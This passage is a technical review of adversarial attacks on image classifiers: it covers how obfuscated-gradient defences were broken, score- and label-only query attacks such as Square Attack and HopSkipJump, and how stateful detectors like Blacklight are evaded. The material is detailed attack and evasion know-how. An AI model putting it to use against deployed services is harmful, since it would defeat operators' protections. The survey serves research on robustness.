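Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on a kind of gradient masking, the effect that Papernot and colleagues had met in 2016. In this kind, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, the defence's own design makes the gradient useless. The methods defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

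| Defence | What it does | Test images | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a bar of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags pictures by their distance from others inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | Cleans or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
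| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the output of an image generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
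| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows do not rank the defences, because MNIST is a much easier task than the others and cascade adversarial training was tested against perturbations only half as large as those used against ordinary adversarial training. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

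The 0% for Guo's transformations is the accuracy of the strongest one at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues considered. Before attacking it, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the original result of over 60%. They give no separate figures for the other four transformations, but describe how to bypass all five: EOT for cropping and rescaling, BPDA for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both for total variation minimisation and quilting.

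Adversarial training does not hide the gradient, and on its own it kept 47% accuracy under attack. Adding a defence that hides the gradient could lower that accuracy. A network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. The attack used to generate the training examples could not handle the encoding, so the network had been trained only against a weak attack.

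The original results already showed signs of the trouble. Adversarial examples transferred from another model had cut the same network's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with the parameters can do everything an attacker without them can, so such a result means that something is wrong with the white-box attack itself. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or an attack of many steps may do no better than an attack of one. An attack may also succeed less than 100% of the time with no limit on changes to the picture, even though the attacker could simply replace the picture.

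### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested against an adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, but designers still overestimated robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the robustness of every one below what its designers had claimed. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, before knowing whether the attacks would work, and reported all thirteen results. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other had not replied.

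ME-Net, an input transformation much like total variation minimisation, drops pixels at random and rebuilds the picture by filling in the missing values of a matrix. In the original evaluation, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35% under BPDA, but that attack did not average gradients over the random choice of pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. A version combined with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, though the same kind of network has more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone.

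The idea behind ME-Net had some value, because training on masked and reconstructed images made the classifier slightly more robust. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the transformation and attacked the classifier alone, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Without this test, it would have been easy to credit that robustness to the transformation.

Mixup Inference blends the incoming picture with other pictures at random and averages the classifier's scores over the blends. The original evaluation mistakenly used several attacks that each ignored this averaging, and only averaged the resulting perturbations afterwards. Accuracy under this test was reported as about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients inside the attack, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without the defence.

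The other transformation keeps only the strongest frequency patterns in a picture, much as JPEG does, and is meant to stop attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Its designers showed that it undid adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier. Tramèr and colleagues found that the transformation was differentiable, so they could use an ordinary attack on the transformation and classifier together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 reported for a model with no defence.

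Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate an adaptive attack. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole system, including the transformation, with the simplest method that might work and enough steps for it to finish. They also recommend an objective for which a better value always means a stronger attack. Several defences had looked good only because the attacker was maximising something that did not lead to a wrong label.

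They used existing tools and did not need to reduce accuracy to zero to make their point. For example, the accuracy of one detector they tested, built from adversarially trained models, fell from 55% to 37%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of defences being proposed and broken. It still lists adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that the method scales poorly to larger models.

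### Why query attackers need neither method

BPDA and EOT correct the gradient that an attacker computes from the model's parameters. An attacker who relies on queries does not compute this gradient. If the service applies a fixed transformation g and then a classifier f, it returns f(g(x)) for a picture x. The attacker can therefore measure how changing a pixel affects the margin of the whole defended system, without knowing that g exists. If the search succeeds, it finds a picture that the defended system misclassifies, and will misclassify every time because g is fixed.

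Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which querying a model works better than using its parameters. If any undefended network's scores are rounded extremely finely, the computed gradient is zero or undefined, but comparing the scores of two nearby pictures still shows which way to change the picture. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences they studied, is a less artificial case. It sets all but the largest values in each layer of a network to zero, which makes the scores change abruptly. Its designers had tested transfer attacks but no attacks that query the model for scores or labels. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at each step, much as query attackers do to estimate a gradient. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training.

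Coarser rounding, such as the eight levels above, does interfere with some queries. ZOO, the 2017 attack that measures the gradient one value at a time, compares two pictures in which a single value differs by 0.0002. The thresholds are 0.143 apart, so the two values round to the same level about 99.9% of the time and the attacker sees no difference. The attacker could get a signal back by using larger steps. NES is less affected because it moves all the values at once in random directions. With σ = 0.001, about 1.1% of the values, or about 3,000 in a picture of 268,203, fall on opposite sides of a threshold in the two pictures it compares. Each of these jumps by 0.143 in the direction of its shift. The jumps make single estimates noisier, but over many directions they average out to the right slope.

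Bokobza and Mirsky tested several fixed transformations against query attacks while evaluating their own defence. They limited changes to 0.05 in the maximum norm and allowed 10,000 queries per image. They used standard attacks without adapting them to the defence. The table gives attack failure rates for CIFAR-10 as fractions. Square Attack and SimBA are score-based and work by trying changes and keeping those that help, while SignOPT uses only the predicted label.

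| Transformation | Accuracy on clean pictures | NES | Square Attack | Bandit | SimBA | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Average smoothing | 42% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.163 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 83% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.049 | 0.566 |
| JPEG compression | 79.4% | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.445 | 0.77 | 0.713 |
| Feature squeezing | 92% | 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.048 | 0.838 |

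The transformations gave almost no protection against NES and Square Attack. JPEG compression lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by almost 13 percentage points and stopped only about one NES attack in 5,000. Square Attack succeeded every time against all four transformations on ImageNet. Bokobza and Mirsky had an interest in showing that older defences were weak, but the attacks they used were not tailored to these defences, and an adaptive attacker would have done at least as well.

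SimBA's failure rate of 0.77 against JPEG is an exception. SimBA tries one small change at a time, and JPEG's rounding can erase a small change before it affects the scores. If that is the reason, larger changes should help the attacker, and they did. When Bokobza and Mirsky doubled SimBA's step size, its failure rate fell to 0.581, and at ten times the original size it was 0.108. On ImageNet, JPEG gave no protection even at the ordinary step size, with SimBA's failure rate at 0.215 against JPEG and 0.237 against no defence.

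The bandit attack's failure is harder to explain. With steps ten times as large, its failure rate against JPEG on CIFAR-10 fell much less, from 0.445 to 0.378. Perhaps this is because the step size sets how far the attack moves after each comparison, not how far apart the two compared pictures are. If the pictures are so close together that JPEG removes most of the difference between them, the attack will choose its direction badly, and larger steps will not help much.

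The defences worked best against label-only attacks. Feature squeezing barely reduced accuracy on clean pictures, yet 83.8% of SignOPT attacks failed against it on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% on ImageNet, where 16.2% failed without a defence. Label-only attacks have to find the exact point at which the label changes, and rounding or smoothing may disrupt the search by moving that point. Bokobza and Mirsky did not repeat these attacks with larger steps, which worked for SimBA, so it is unclear how much of the protection would remain if an attacker used them.

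## 2018–2023: attacks that use random search or only the predicted label

SimBA and Square Attack try random changes and keep those that help, instead of estimating a gradient. They can therefore take a step after a single query, whereas NES used 50. Label-only attacks came to need fewer queries by searching along the decision boundary, the surface on which the predicted label changes. There, the label alone is almost as informative as a score.

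### SimBA: one direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, the 2019 paper that introduced SimBA, describes a program of fewer than 20 lines.

1. Fix a set of directions that are all at right angles to each other. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel.
2. Pick an unused direction at random and add a step of length 0.2 along it.
3. If the probability of the original class falls, keep the step. Otherwise try subtracting it instead.
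4. If neither helps, drop the direction. Go back to step 2 until the label changes.

SimBA takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average. Because its directions are at right angles to each other and it uses each only once, no two steps can cancel or reinforce each other. After T accepted steps, the image is 0.2√T from the original in the Euclidean norm, so 625 steps reach a distance limit of 5.

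SimBA uses the probability of the original class instead of the margin. In the earlier three-class example, SimBA would have kept the second change, which lowered the score for "cat" but widened its lead. This cruder rule still works because another class must overtake "cat" if the probability of "cat" falls far enough.

A second version, SimBA-DCT, changes the whole picture with smooth waves of light and dark from the discrete cosine transform, instead of changing single pixels. It starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. On a ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a random wave lowered the probability of the original class 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a random pixel value. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

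| Attack | What it reads | Average queries | Average Euclidean change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandit, earlier gradients and tiles | Scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | Scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack, low frequencies | Label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |

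A few difficult pictures raise SimBA's average query counts. The medians are 944 queries for SimBA and 582 for SimBA-DCT. The two label-only attacks have a 100% success rate by design, since they start from a picture that the model already misclassifies and then try to bring it closer to the original.

In targeted attacks, SimBA with single pixels succeeded on every picture, while SimBA-DCT, which uses low-frequency waves, still had no adversarial example for about 2.5% of them after 60,000 queries. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tested a set of directions built from the main patterns in adversarial gradients. This set did clearly better than single pixels but only matched the waves, which suggests that low-frequency waves are close to the best that any single fixed set can do.

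### Square Attack: repainting ever smaller squares

SimBA's steps are small, and it can't undo a bad one, because every later step is at right angles to it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems. Its maximum-norm version relies on an observation from earlier work that successful perturbations usually change every value by the full budget, up or down, so the attacker only has to choose a sign for each value. Square Attack chooses the signs by random search. The earlier Parsimonious Attack treats the choice as a discrete optimisation problem, according to *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks.

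With a budget of 0.05 and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it runs as follows.

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by 0.05, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, toss a coin and set the whole square either 0.05 above the original picture or 0.05 below it.
3. Query the model. If the margin fell, keep the new square, and otherwise restore the old one.
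4. Repeat with smaller squares as the attack goes on, and stop as soon as the margin is negative.

The squares start at 5% of the picture's area, or 50 pixels a side. Andriushchenko and colleagues halve the area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and at four later points, which reduces the side to 35, 25, 18 and 13 pixels, and finally to 3. Large squares make fast progress early on, when almost any change of sign might help. Later, when most of the picture already suits the attacker, a large square would do more harm than good. A new square can also overwrite part of an old one, which allows the attack to correct earlier mistakes.

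The shape matters because the first layer of most image classifiers slides small square filters over the picture, and a filter reacts most strongly when the attacker has changed every pixel it covers. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the largest number of filter positions. They also tested each choice separately on a ResNet-50. An attack that changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, each with its own random sign, needed 401 queries on average. Gathering the pixels into a square reduced this to 153, and giving each colour a single sign within the square reduced it to 73. Starting from stripes instead of random values had a smaller effect on the average, reducing it from 91 to 73, but cut the median from 26 to 11.

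On another network, VGG-16, Square Attack needed a median of one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures. On Inception V3, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of pictures and needed 197 queries on average, while the bandit attack failed on 3.4% and needed 957.

Under the Euclidean norm, the attacker can't set every value to its limit, because all the changes share one budget. Square Attack therefore erases the perturbation in one square to strengthen it in another. With a budget of 5 on Inception V3, it failed on 7.1% of pictures, compared with 35.5% for SimBA-DCT. It needed more queries on average, 1,100 compared with 651, but on the pictures where both of these and the bandit attack succeeded, it needed 352 and SimBA-DCT needed 647.

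Random search is also less affected by gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a Euclidean budget of 2.5 to attack an MNIST network that other researchers had trained against adversarial examples in the maximum norm. A standard white-box attack with 100 restarts left the network with 36.0% accuracy. One run of Square Attack, with at most 10,000 queries and no access to the parameters, left it with 2.4%. SimBA left it with 75.8%, so random search alone does not guarantee a strong attack.

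The same kind of network was far harder to break in the norm it had been trained for. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, it kept 88.25% accuracy after 50 runs of Square Attack, each with up to 20,000 queries. Its robustness in this norm was real, and the best white-box attack lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 88.13%.

Square Attack almost always succeeds against ordinary networks, which have no such protection. Javeri and colleagues ran it in 2026 with a budget of 0.05 in the maximum norm and a cap of 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 99.38% of CIFAR-10 pictures for a ResNet-18, using 112 queries on average when it succeeded, and on 99.47% of ImageNet pictures for a ResNet-50, using 134. It also succeeded on 97.90% of pictures for a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches instead of sliding filters over it. Under the same conditions, the bandit attack reached 98.03%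 on CIFAR-10 but only 87.05% on the ResNet-50. At the $1.50 per thousand queries that Google charged in 2019, a successful Square Attack would cost about 20 cents a picture.

### The Boundary Attack

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns nothing from queries close to the original picture, because they all return the same label. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies, however different it is from the original. An untargeted attack can start from random noise, and a targeted attack can start from any picture of the target class.

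In each round, the attacker moves the picture a short way in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original unchanged, then moves it slightly towards the original. If the model still misclassifies the result, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise returns to the previous picture. The picture moves along the decision boundary and gradually gets closer to the original.

The attacker also has to choose the lengths of the two moves. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves will end on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the boundary to be nearly flat over their length, so the attacker shortens them. The attacker adjusts the inward move in the same way, and the attack has converged when the length of this move is almost zero.

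On a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack eventually found changes about as small as those of good white-box attacks. Its median squared change was a third larger than DeepFool's and less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack. But it took 1.2 million queries per picture to converge, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes. An attacker who only wants a picture that looks right to people can stop much sooner. In one targeted attack, after about 10,000 queries, the picture clearly showed a tiger cat but the network still labelled it "Dalmatian".

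Hiding or flattening the scores does not stop an attack that uses only the predicted label. Brendel and colleagues showed this with defensive distillation, a training method that pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that its gradient vanishes. Distillation had reduced the success rate of some white-box attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples on a distilled MNIST network, with a median squared change of 0.0042 per pixel, compared with 0.0036 without distillation. Fu and colleagues say that their own defence, which alters scores but never labels, has no effect on label-only attacks.

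Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one that recognises more than 500 brands and one that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities, using only the top name each model returned. They found these models harder to fool than ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise. They showed five pictures for each model and gave no success rate.

### HopSkipJump: counting votes at the boundary

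The Boundary Attack uses each label only to accept or reject a move. A rejected move still indicates which way the boundary lies, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses that information. Each round of the attack has three parts.

The attacker first finds the boundary by bisecting the line segment between the original picture and a misclassified one. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries shorten the segment to 1/1024 of its original length.

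At the boundary, the attacker estimates which direction leads most steeply into the misclassified region. Let x be the boundary picture and u₁ to u_B random directions of length 1. The attacker queries x + δu for each direction, where δ is small, and records a vote φ of +1 if the model misclassifies the result and −1 if it gives the original label. The estimate is

ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

with the sum running over b from 1 to B. A direction with a plus vote counts as it is, and one with a minus vote counts reversed.

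Finally, the attacker jumps from the boundary in the estimated direction. In round t, the attacker first tries a jump equal to the distance to the original divided by √t. If the model doesn't misclassify the picture there, the attacker halves the jump until it does. The new picture is usually further from the original, but a straight line from it back to the original crosses the boundary at a closer point, which the next bisection finds.

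An invented picture with two pixel values, a and b, shows the whole cycle. The model labels a picture "dog" if 3a + 4b is more than 2.6 and "cat" otherwise. The original has a = 0.2 and b = 0.2, which gives 1.4, so the model labels it "cat". The attacker doesn't know the rule, but has found that (0.9, 0.2) is labelled "dog". Bisecting between the two pictures gives "cat" at a = 0.55, "dog" at 0.725 and "dog" at 0.6375, and continues towards the boundary at (0.6, 0.2), which is 0.4 from the original. The attacker then sends four pictures around that point, in directions chosen here to make the arithmetic easy. A real attack uses random directions.

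| Direction | Picture sent | 3a + 4b | Label | Vote | Vote times direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (0.61, 0.20) | 2.63 | Dog | +1 | (1, 0) |
| Up | (0.60, 0.21) | 2.64 | Dog | +1 | (0, 1) |
| Left | (0.59, 0.20) | 2.57 | Cat | −1 | (1, 0) |
| Down | (0.60, 0.19) | 2.56 | Cat | −1 | (0, 1) |

The average of the last column is (0.5, 0.5), which points along the diagonal. The steepest direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the estimate from four labels is off by about 8 degrees. A jump of 0.4 along the diagonal leads to (0.88, 0.48), which the model labels a dog. Bisecting between that point and the original finds the boundary at (0.46, 0.31), which reduces the distance to the original from 0.40 to 0.28. Another round with the same four directions reduces it to 0.26, and the shortest possible distance is 0.24.

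Votes lose surprisingly little compared with scores. Suppose the boundary is flat near x, and let g be the true direction, with length 1. The vote for u is then the sign of g·u, so φu always has a part of size |g·u| pointing along g. For random directions of length 1 in a picture with d values, this part averages about √(2/πd), while the sideways parts average out to zero. The calculation used earlier for the NES estimator now gives a cosine between ĝ and g of roughly

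√(B/(B + πd/2)).

For a 224 by 224 colour picture and 100 label queries, the accuracy of the estimated slope is 0.021. An attacker who used scores to measure the slope along 100 directions would get 0.026. The label-only estimate is only about a fifth less accurate, and it needs one query per direction, while mirrored score queries need two.

This works only very close to the boundary. A random direction in a picture with many values is almost parallel to the boundary, so moving δ along it typically brings the picture only δ/√d nearer to the other side. If x is much further from the boundary than that, all the votes are the same and give no information. Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance from the original divided by d, and in the Euclidean version they bisect until the remaining segment is 1/(d√d) of its starting length. For a 224 by 224 colour picture that is about one part in 58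 million, which takes 26 queries. They take 100√t votes in round t, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. When the votes are uneven, they subtract the average vote from each, which makes the estimate less noisy.

The table gives the median Euclidean distance from the original after a fixed number of queries, for 100 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
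|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | Any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump | Chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump's median perturbation for untargeted attacks, measured in the maximum norm, was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. A typical image thus needs somewhat more than 1,000 queries to come within the usual budget of 0.05. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 queries on the same type of network. If gradients can be estimated nearly as well from labels as from scores, most of this gap must have other causes. Square Attack stays within the budget from its first query and stops at the first wrong label, while HopSkipJump starts with a perturbation far above the budget and has to shrink it. HopSkipJump also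 samples random directions without Square Attack's assumptions about which patterns fool a network.

Targeted attacks still needed many queries, and the median change in the maximum norm was 0.091 even after 20,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that the starting picture is one reason, because an arbitrary picture of the target class may lead the attack to a part of the boundary that never comes close to the original.

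### Shortcuts from geometry

HopSkipJump jumps away from the boundary and returns along a straight line, but the length of the jump is a guess. Later attacks used geometry instead of guessing. According to *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), GeoDA (2020) was among the first to treat the boundary as flat near the original image. The closest point on a flat boundary is where a line from the original meets it at a right angle. Every point on a semicircle forms a right angle with the two ends of its diameter. So if the attacker draws a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point, the closest boundary point in that plane must lie on it.

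In the two-value example, the semicircle runs from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2). It starts in the "dog" region and crosses into the "cat" region at (0.344, 0.392), exactly 0.24 from the original. Bisecting along the curve therefore finds the best point in one search, whereas HopSkipJump had reached 0.26 after two rounds.

A real picture has far more than two values, so the attacker must choose a plane for the semicircle. SurFree (2021) uses random directions and avoids the queries that HopSkipJump uses for votes. CGBA (2023) takes votes and searches in the plane that contains the original, the current boundary point and the estimated direction. For targeted attacks, it also tries several pictures of the target class and starts from the one with the best boundary point. This takes extra queries but addresses the problem Chen and colleagues noticed. The gain from the semicircle depends on how flat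 the boundary is and, in CGBA, on how good the votes are.

### Rounding, resizing and cropping

Label-only attacks depend on tiny differences between queries, so they are sensitive to how a service processes a picture before classifying it. With HopSkipJump's default settings and a distance of 2.3 from the original, the pictures sent for voting differ from the boundary picture by about 0.00000004 in a typical value. Ordinary image files have 256 levels per colour, spaced 0.004 apart. This spacing is about 100,000 times larger than the differences, so saving the pictures as ordinary files would erase them. An attacker who can only upload such files must use a much larger δ, which reduces accuracy where the boundary is curved. A defence that rounds colours more coarsely makes this worse, which may help explain why feature squeezing did so well against SignOPT.

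Resizing causes a different loss. Suppose a service accepts pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and shrinks them to 224 by 224 for its classifier. The attacker's picture has 3,145,728 values, but the classifier receives only 150,528, so shrinking removes most of each random direction. By the formula for the cosine, the attacker needs about 21 times as many votes for an equally good estimate. Cropping has a similar but milder effect. If the service cuts a picture of 256 by 256 to its central 224 by 224, 23% of the pixels have no influence on the label, yet any change there still counts towards the distance from the original.

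Neither loss protects the classifier from an attacker who knows about it. The attacker can draw each random direction at 224 by 224 and enlarge it to fit, which recovers most of what resizing removed, and can leave the cropped border unchanged. An attacker who doesn't know exactly what the service does can still use low-frequency changes, which survive many alterations. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* cites 2018 work by Guo, Frank and Weinberger, who found that input transformations could hinder the Boundary Attack by making the boundary jagged. They also found that restricting the attack's random moves to low frequencies got around these transformations.

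## 2019–2026: detecting attacks from the history of queries

NES sends 50 slightly different copies of a picture at each step. Ordinary customers rarely do this, so a service that stores past queries can try to catch an attacker before the search produces an adversarial example.

### Distance to the nearest stored pictures

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, by Chen and colleagues, proposed this approach in 2019. Its detector for CIFAR-10 pictures keeps a separate history for each account. For each new picture, it finds the most similar pictures in the account's history (50 in the standard version) and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The delay makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query triggered detection.

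Measuring distance pixel by pixel would not work, because rotating or shifting a picture slightly changes many of its pixel values. Chen and colleagues found that this was enough for an attacker to escape. It would also require the service to keep full copies of its customers' pictures. They instead trained an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers. The training uses two similar pictures, with encodings e₁ and e₂, and two dissimilar ones, with encodings e₃ and e₄, and minimises

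‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²).

The first term pulls the encodings of similar pictures together. The second pushes those of dissimilar pictures apart and becomes zero once the distance between them reaches m.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone sent them all in random order. They concede that a real service may need a lower rate. Real traffic may also cause more false alarms than this test, because it can include near-duplicates such as the frames of a video.

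They then attacked their own detector with a method they called query blinding. The attacker disguises each query so that it doesn't resemble earlier ones, but can still work out the answer to the undisguised query. The detector withstood this attack.

The detector had a simpler weakness, which Feng, Hooda and colleagues measured in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). It averages over 50 stored pictures, so an attacker can send about 50 queries from each account before losing the account. Square Attack succeeded on 98% of CIFAR-10 pictures with an average of 67 queries and two accounts. None of the six attacks they tried needed more than 21 accounts.

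### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the encoder with a fingerprint that is quick to compute and compare. It keeps one history for all accounts, so changing accounts does not help the attacker. It also rejects suspicious queries instead of banning users. With the usual settings for ImageNet, it works as follows.

1. Round every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, to a multiple of 50.
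2. Slide a window over the rounded values, 50 at a time, and put each window through SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a short string called a hash. Changing even one value in the window produces a completely different hash.
3. Keep 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Reject the picture if about half of its hashes or more match those of an earlier one.

The rounding keeps the hashes of similar pictures the same. NES typically shifts each value by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a quarter of a level on the scale of 0 to 255. If the values are evenly spread, about 0.4% of them round differently after such a shift, so a window of 50 values has about an 82% chance of keeping its hash. SHA-256 is practically impossible to reverse, so even an attacker who knows how Blacklight works cannot calculate the smallest change that would alter a fingerprint.

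Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against attacks that needed thousands of queries, and it detected most of them after two to six queries. It needed just under 40 queries on average to detect the Boundary Attack, which starts from an unrelated picture. In the other attacks, Blacklight flagged more than 90% of all queries, whereas the 2019 detector, which clears its history after each detection, flagged less than 2%. Attackers who continued after being detected succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the 2019 detector and never against Blacklight.

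Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against hypothetical attackers who knew the exact gradient at every query and so needed far fewer queries. Blacklight detected all of the attacks that imitated one standard white-box method and 81% of those that imitated another.

Two related defences followed. PIHA also uses hashes and a shared history, but it blurs each picture before hashing the patterns in small blocks. IIoT-SDA applies the idea to malware. It arranges a program's bytes in a grid, encodes the grid with a neural network and compares the result with the account's earlier submissions.

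### What a rejection reveals

When a service rejects a query, the attacker learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. After enough rejections, the attacker can estimate how different queries must be to avoid rejection, then continue the search with queries that are just different enough. Feng and colleagues built this into six existing attacks and called the method oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS). The attacker does not need to know which defence the service uses, or whether it uses one.

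The table gives attack success rates before and after this change. Feng and colleagues used 100 inputs for each test and allowed up to 100,000 queries per input. They tested Blacklight and PIHA on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 0.05, and IIoT-SDA on malware with a budget of 0.2. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its random directions from a smaller set.

| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | IIoT-SDA |
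|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% → 100% | 14% → 92% | 10% → 97% |
| Square Attack | 0% → 84% | 28% → 87% | 57% → 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% → 50% | 0% → 91% | 0% → 100% |
| QEBA | 0% → 50% | 0% → 96% | 0% → 100% |
| SurFree | 0% → 93% | 0% → 100% | 91% → 98% |
| Boundary Attack | 0% → 38% | 0% → 46% | 0% → 30% |

The original attacks stopped at the first rejection, so some of the improvement comes from continuing after a rejection. When SurFree tried a new direction after each rejection, without learning anything about the threshold, it succeeded on 71% of images against Blacklight and 100% against PIHA. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA, which all estimate gradients, still failed every time against Blacklight with this simpler change, because they needed the information from rejections. Query blinding, which the 2019 detector had withstood, was also weak against Blacklight. Square Attack succeeded on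 25% of ImageNet images with query blinding, and the other five attacks succeeded on none.

Evading the Blacklight detector cost little. A targeted NES attack on a CIFAR-10 picture took about 900 queries without a defence and 1,540 against Blacklight. The extra queries cost less than a dollar at the prices services charged in 2023. The largest cost increase was about $18 per picture, for targeted HopSkipJump attacks on ImageNet.

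Feng and colleagues also tried to repair the defences. They replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with two widely used image hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ, but NES still succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against PDQ. Square Attack succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA together. A service could hide its rejections by answering suspicious queries with random labels. But a customer who sent the same picture twice might then get a wrong label, and an attacker could get an adversarial example without changing the picture.

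### Detection and false alarms

A stricter detector also flags more honest users. Feng and colleagues reduced the number of matching hashes Blacklight needs to reject a picture by raising its distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Its false-alarm rate on about a million small pictures rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and each adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to derive limits on what any such detector can do. They began with a simplified detector that rounds each of a picture's d values to the nearest whole number and flags the picture if every rounded value matches an earlier picture. Each ordinary picture lies near its own whole-number point, and a false alarm can occur when a picture lies far enough from that point to round to another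 one. The attacker sends copies of a picture, adding independent normal noise of standard deviation β to each value.

A copy escapes if even one of its values rounds differently. The detector does best when the picture lies exactly on its point. Each value then has to move by more than 0.5 to round differently, and it stays put with probability 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If α is the false-alarm rate, the detection rate D satisfies

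D ≤ 1 − (1 − α)[1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d].

For a picture with 3,072 values and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this caps detection at 99.8% when β is 0.1, at 82.5% when β is 0.125, and at 8% when β is 0.15. Accepting false alarms on 10% of ordinary pictures would raise the last figure only to 16%. (The paper prints a looser bound, with the probability that all d values round differently in place of the square brackets. That bound is also true, but for pictures of this size it is practically 100% and so rules nothing out.)

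The second theorem covers encoders in general. Suppose the distance between two encodings is always at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the pictures, and the detector flags a query whose encoding is within τ of a stored one. It will then miss any copy with noise longer than τ/K_L. To catch more copies the defender must raise τ, but this also brings more ordinary pictures within range of each other. If M is the average distance between two ordinary pictures, a false-alarm rate of α means that τ can be at most K_U·M/(1 − α). Together these give

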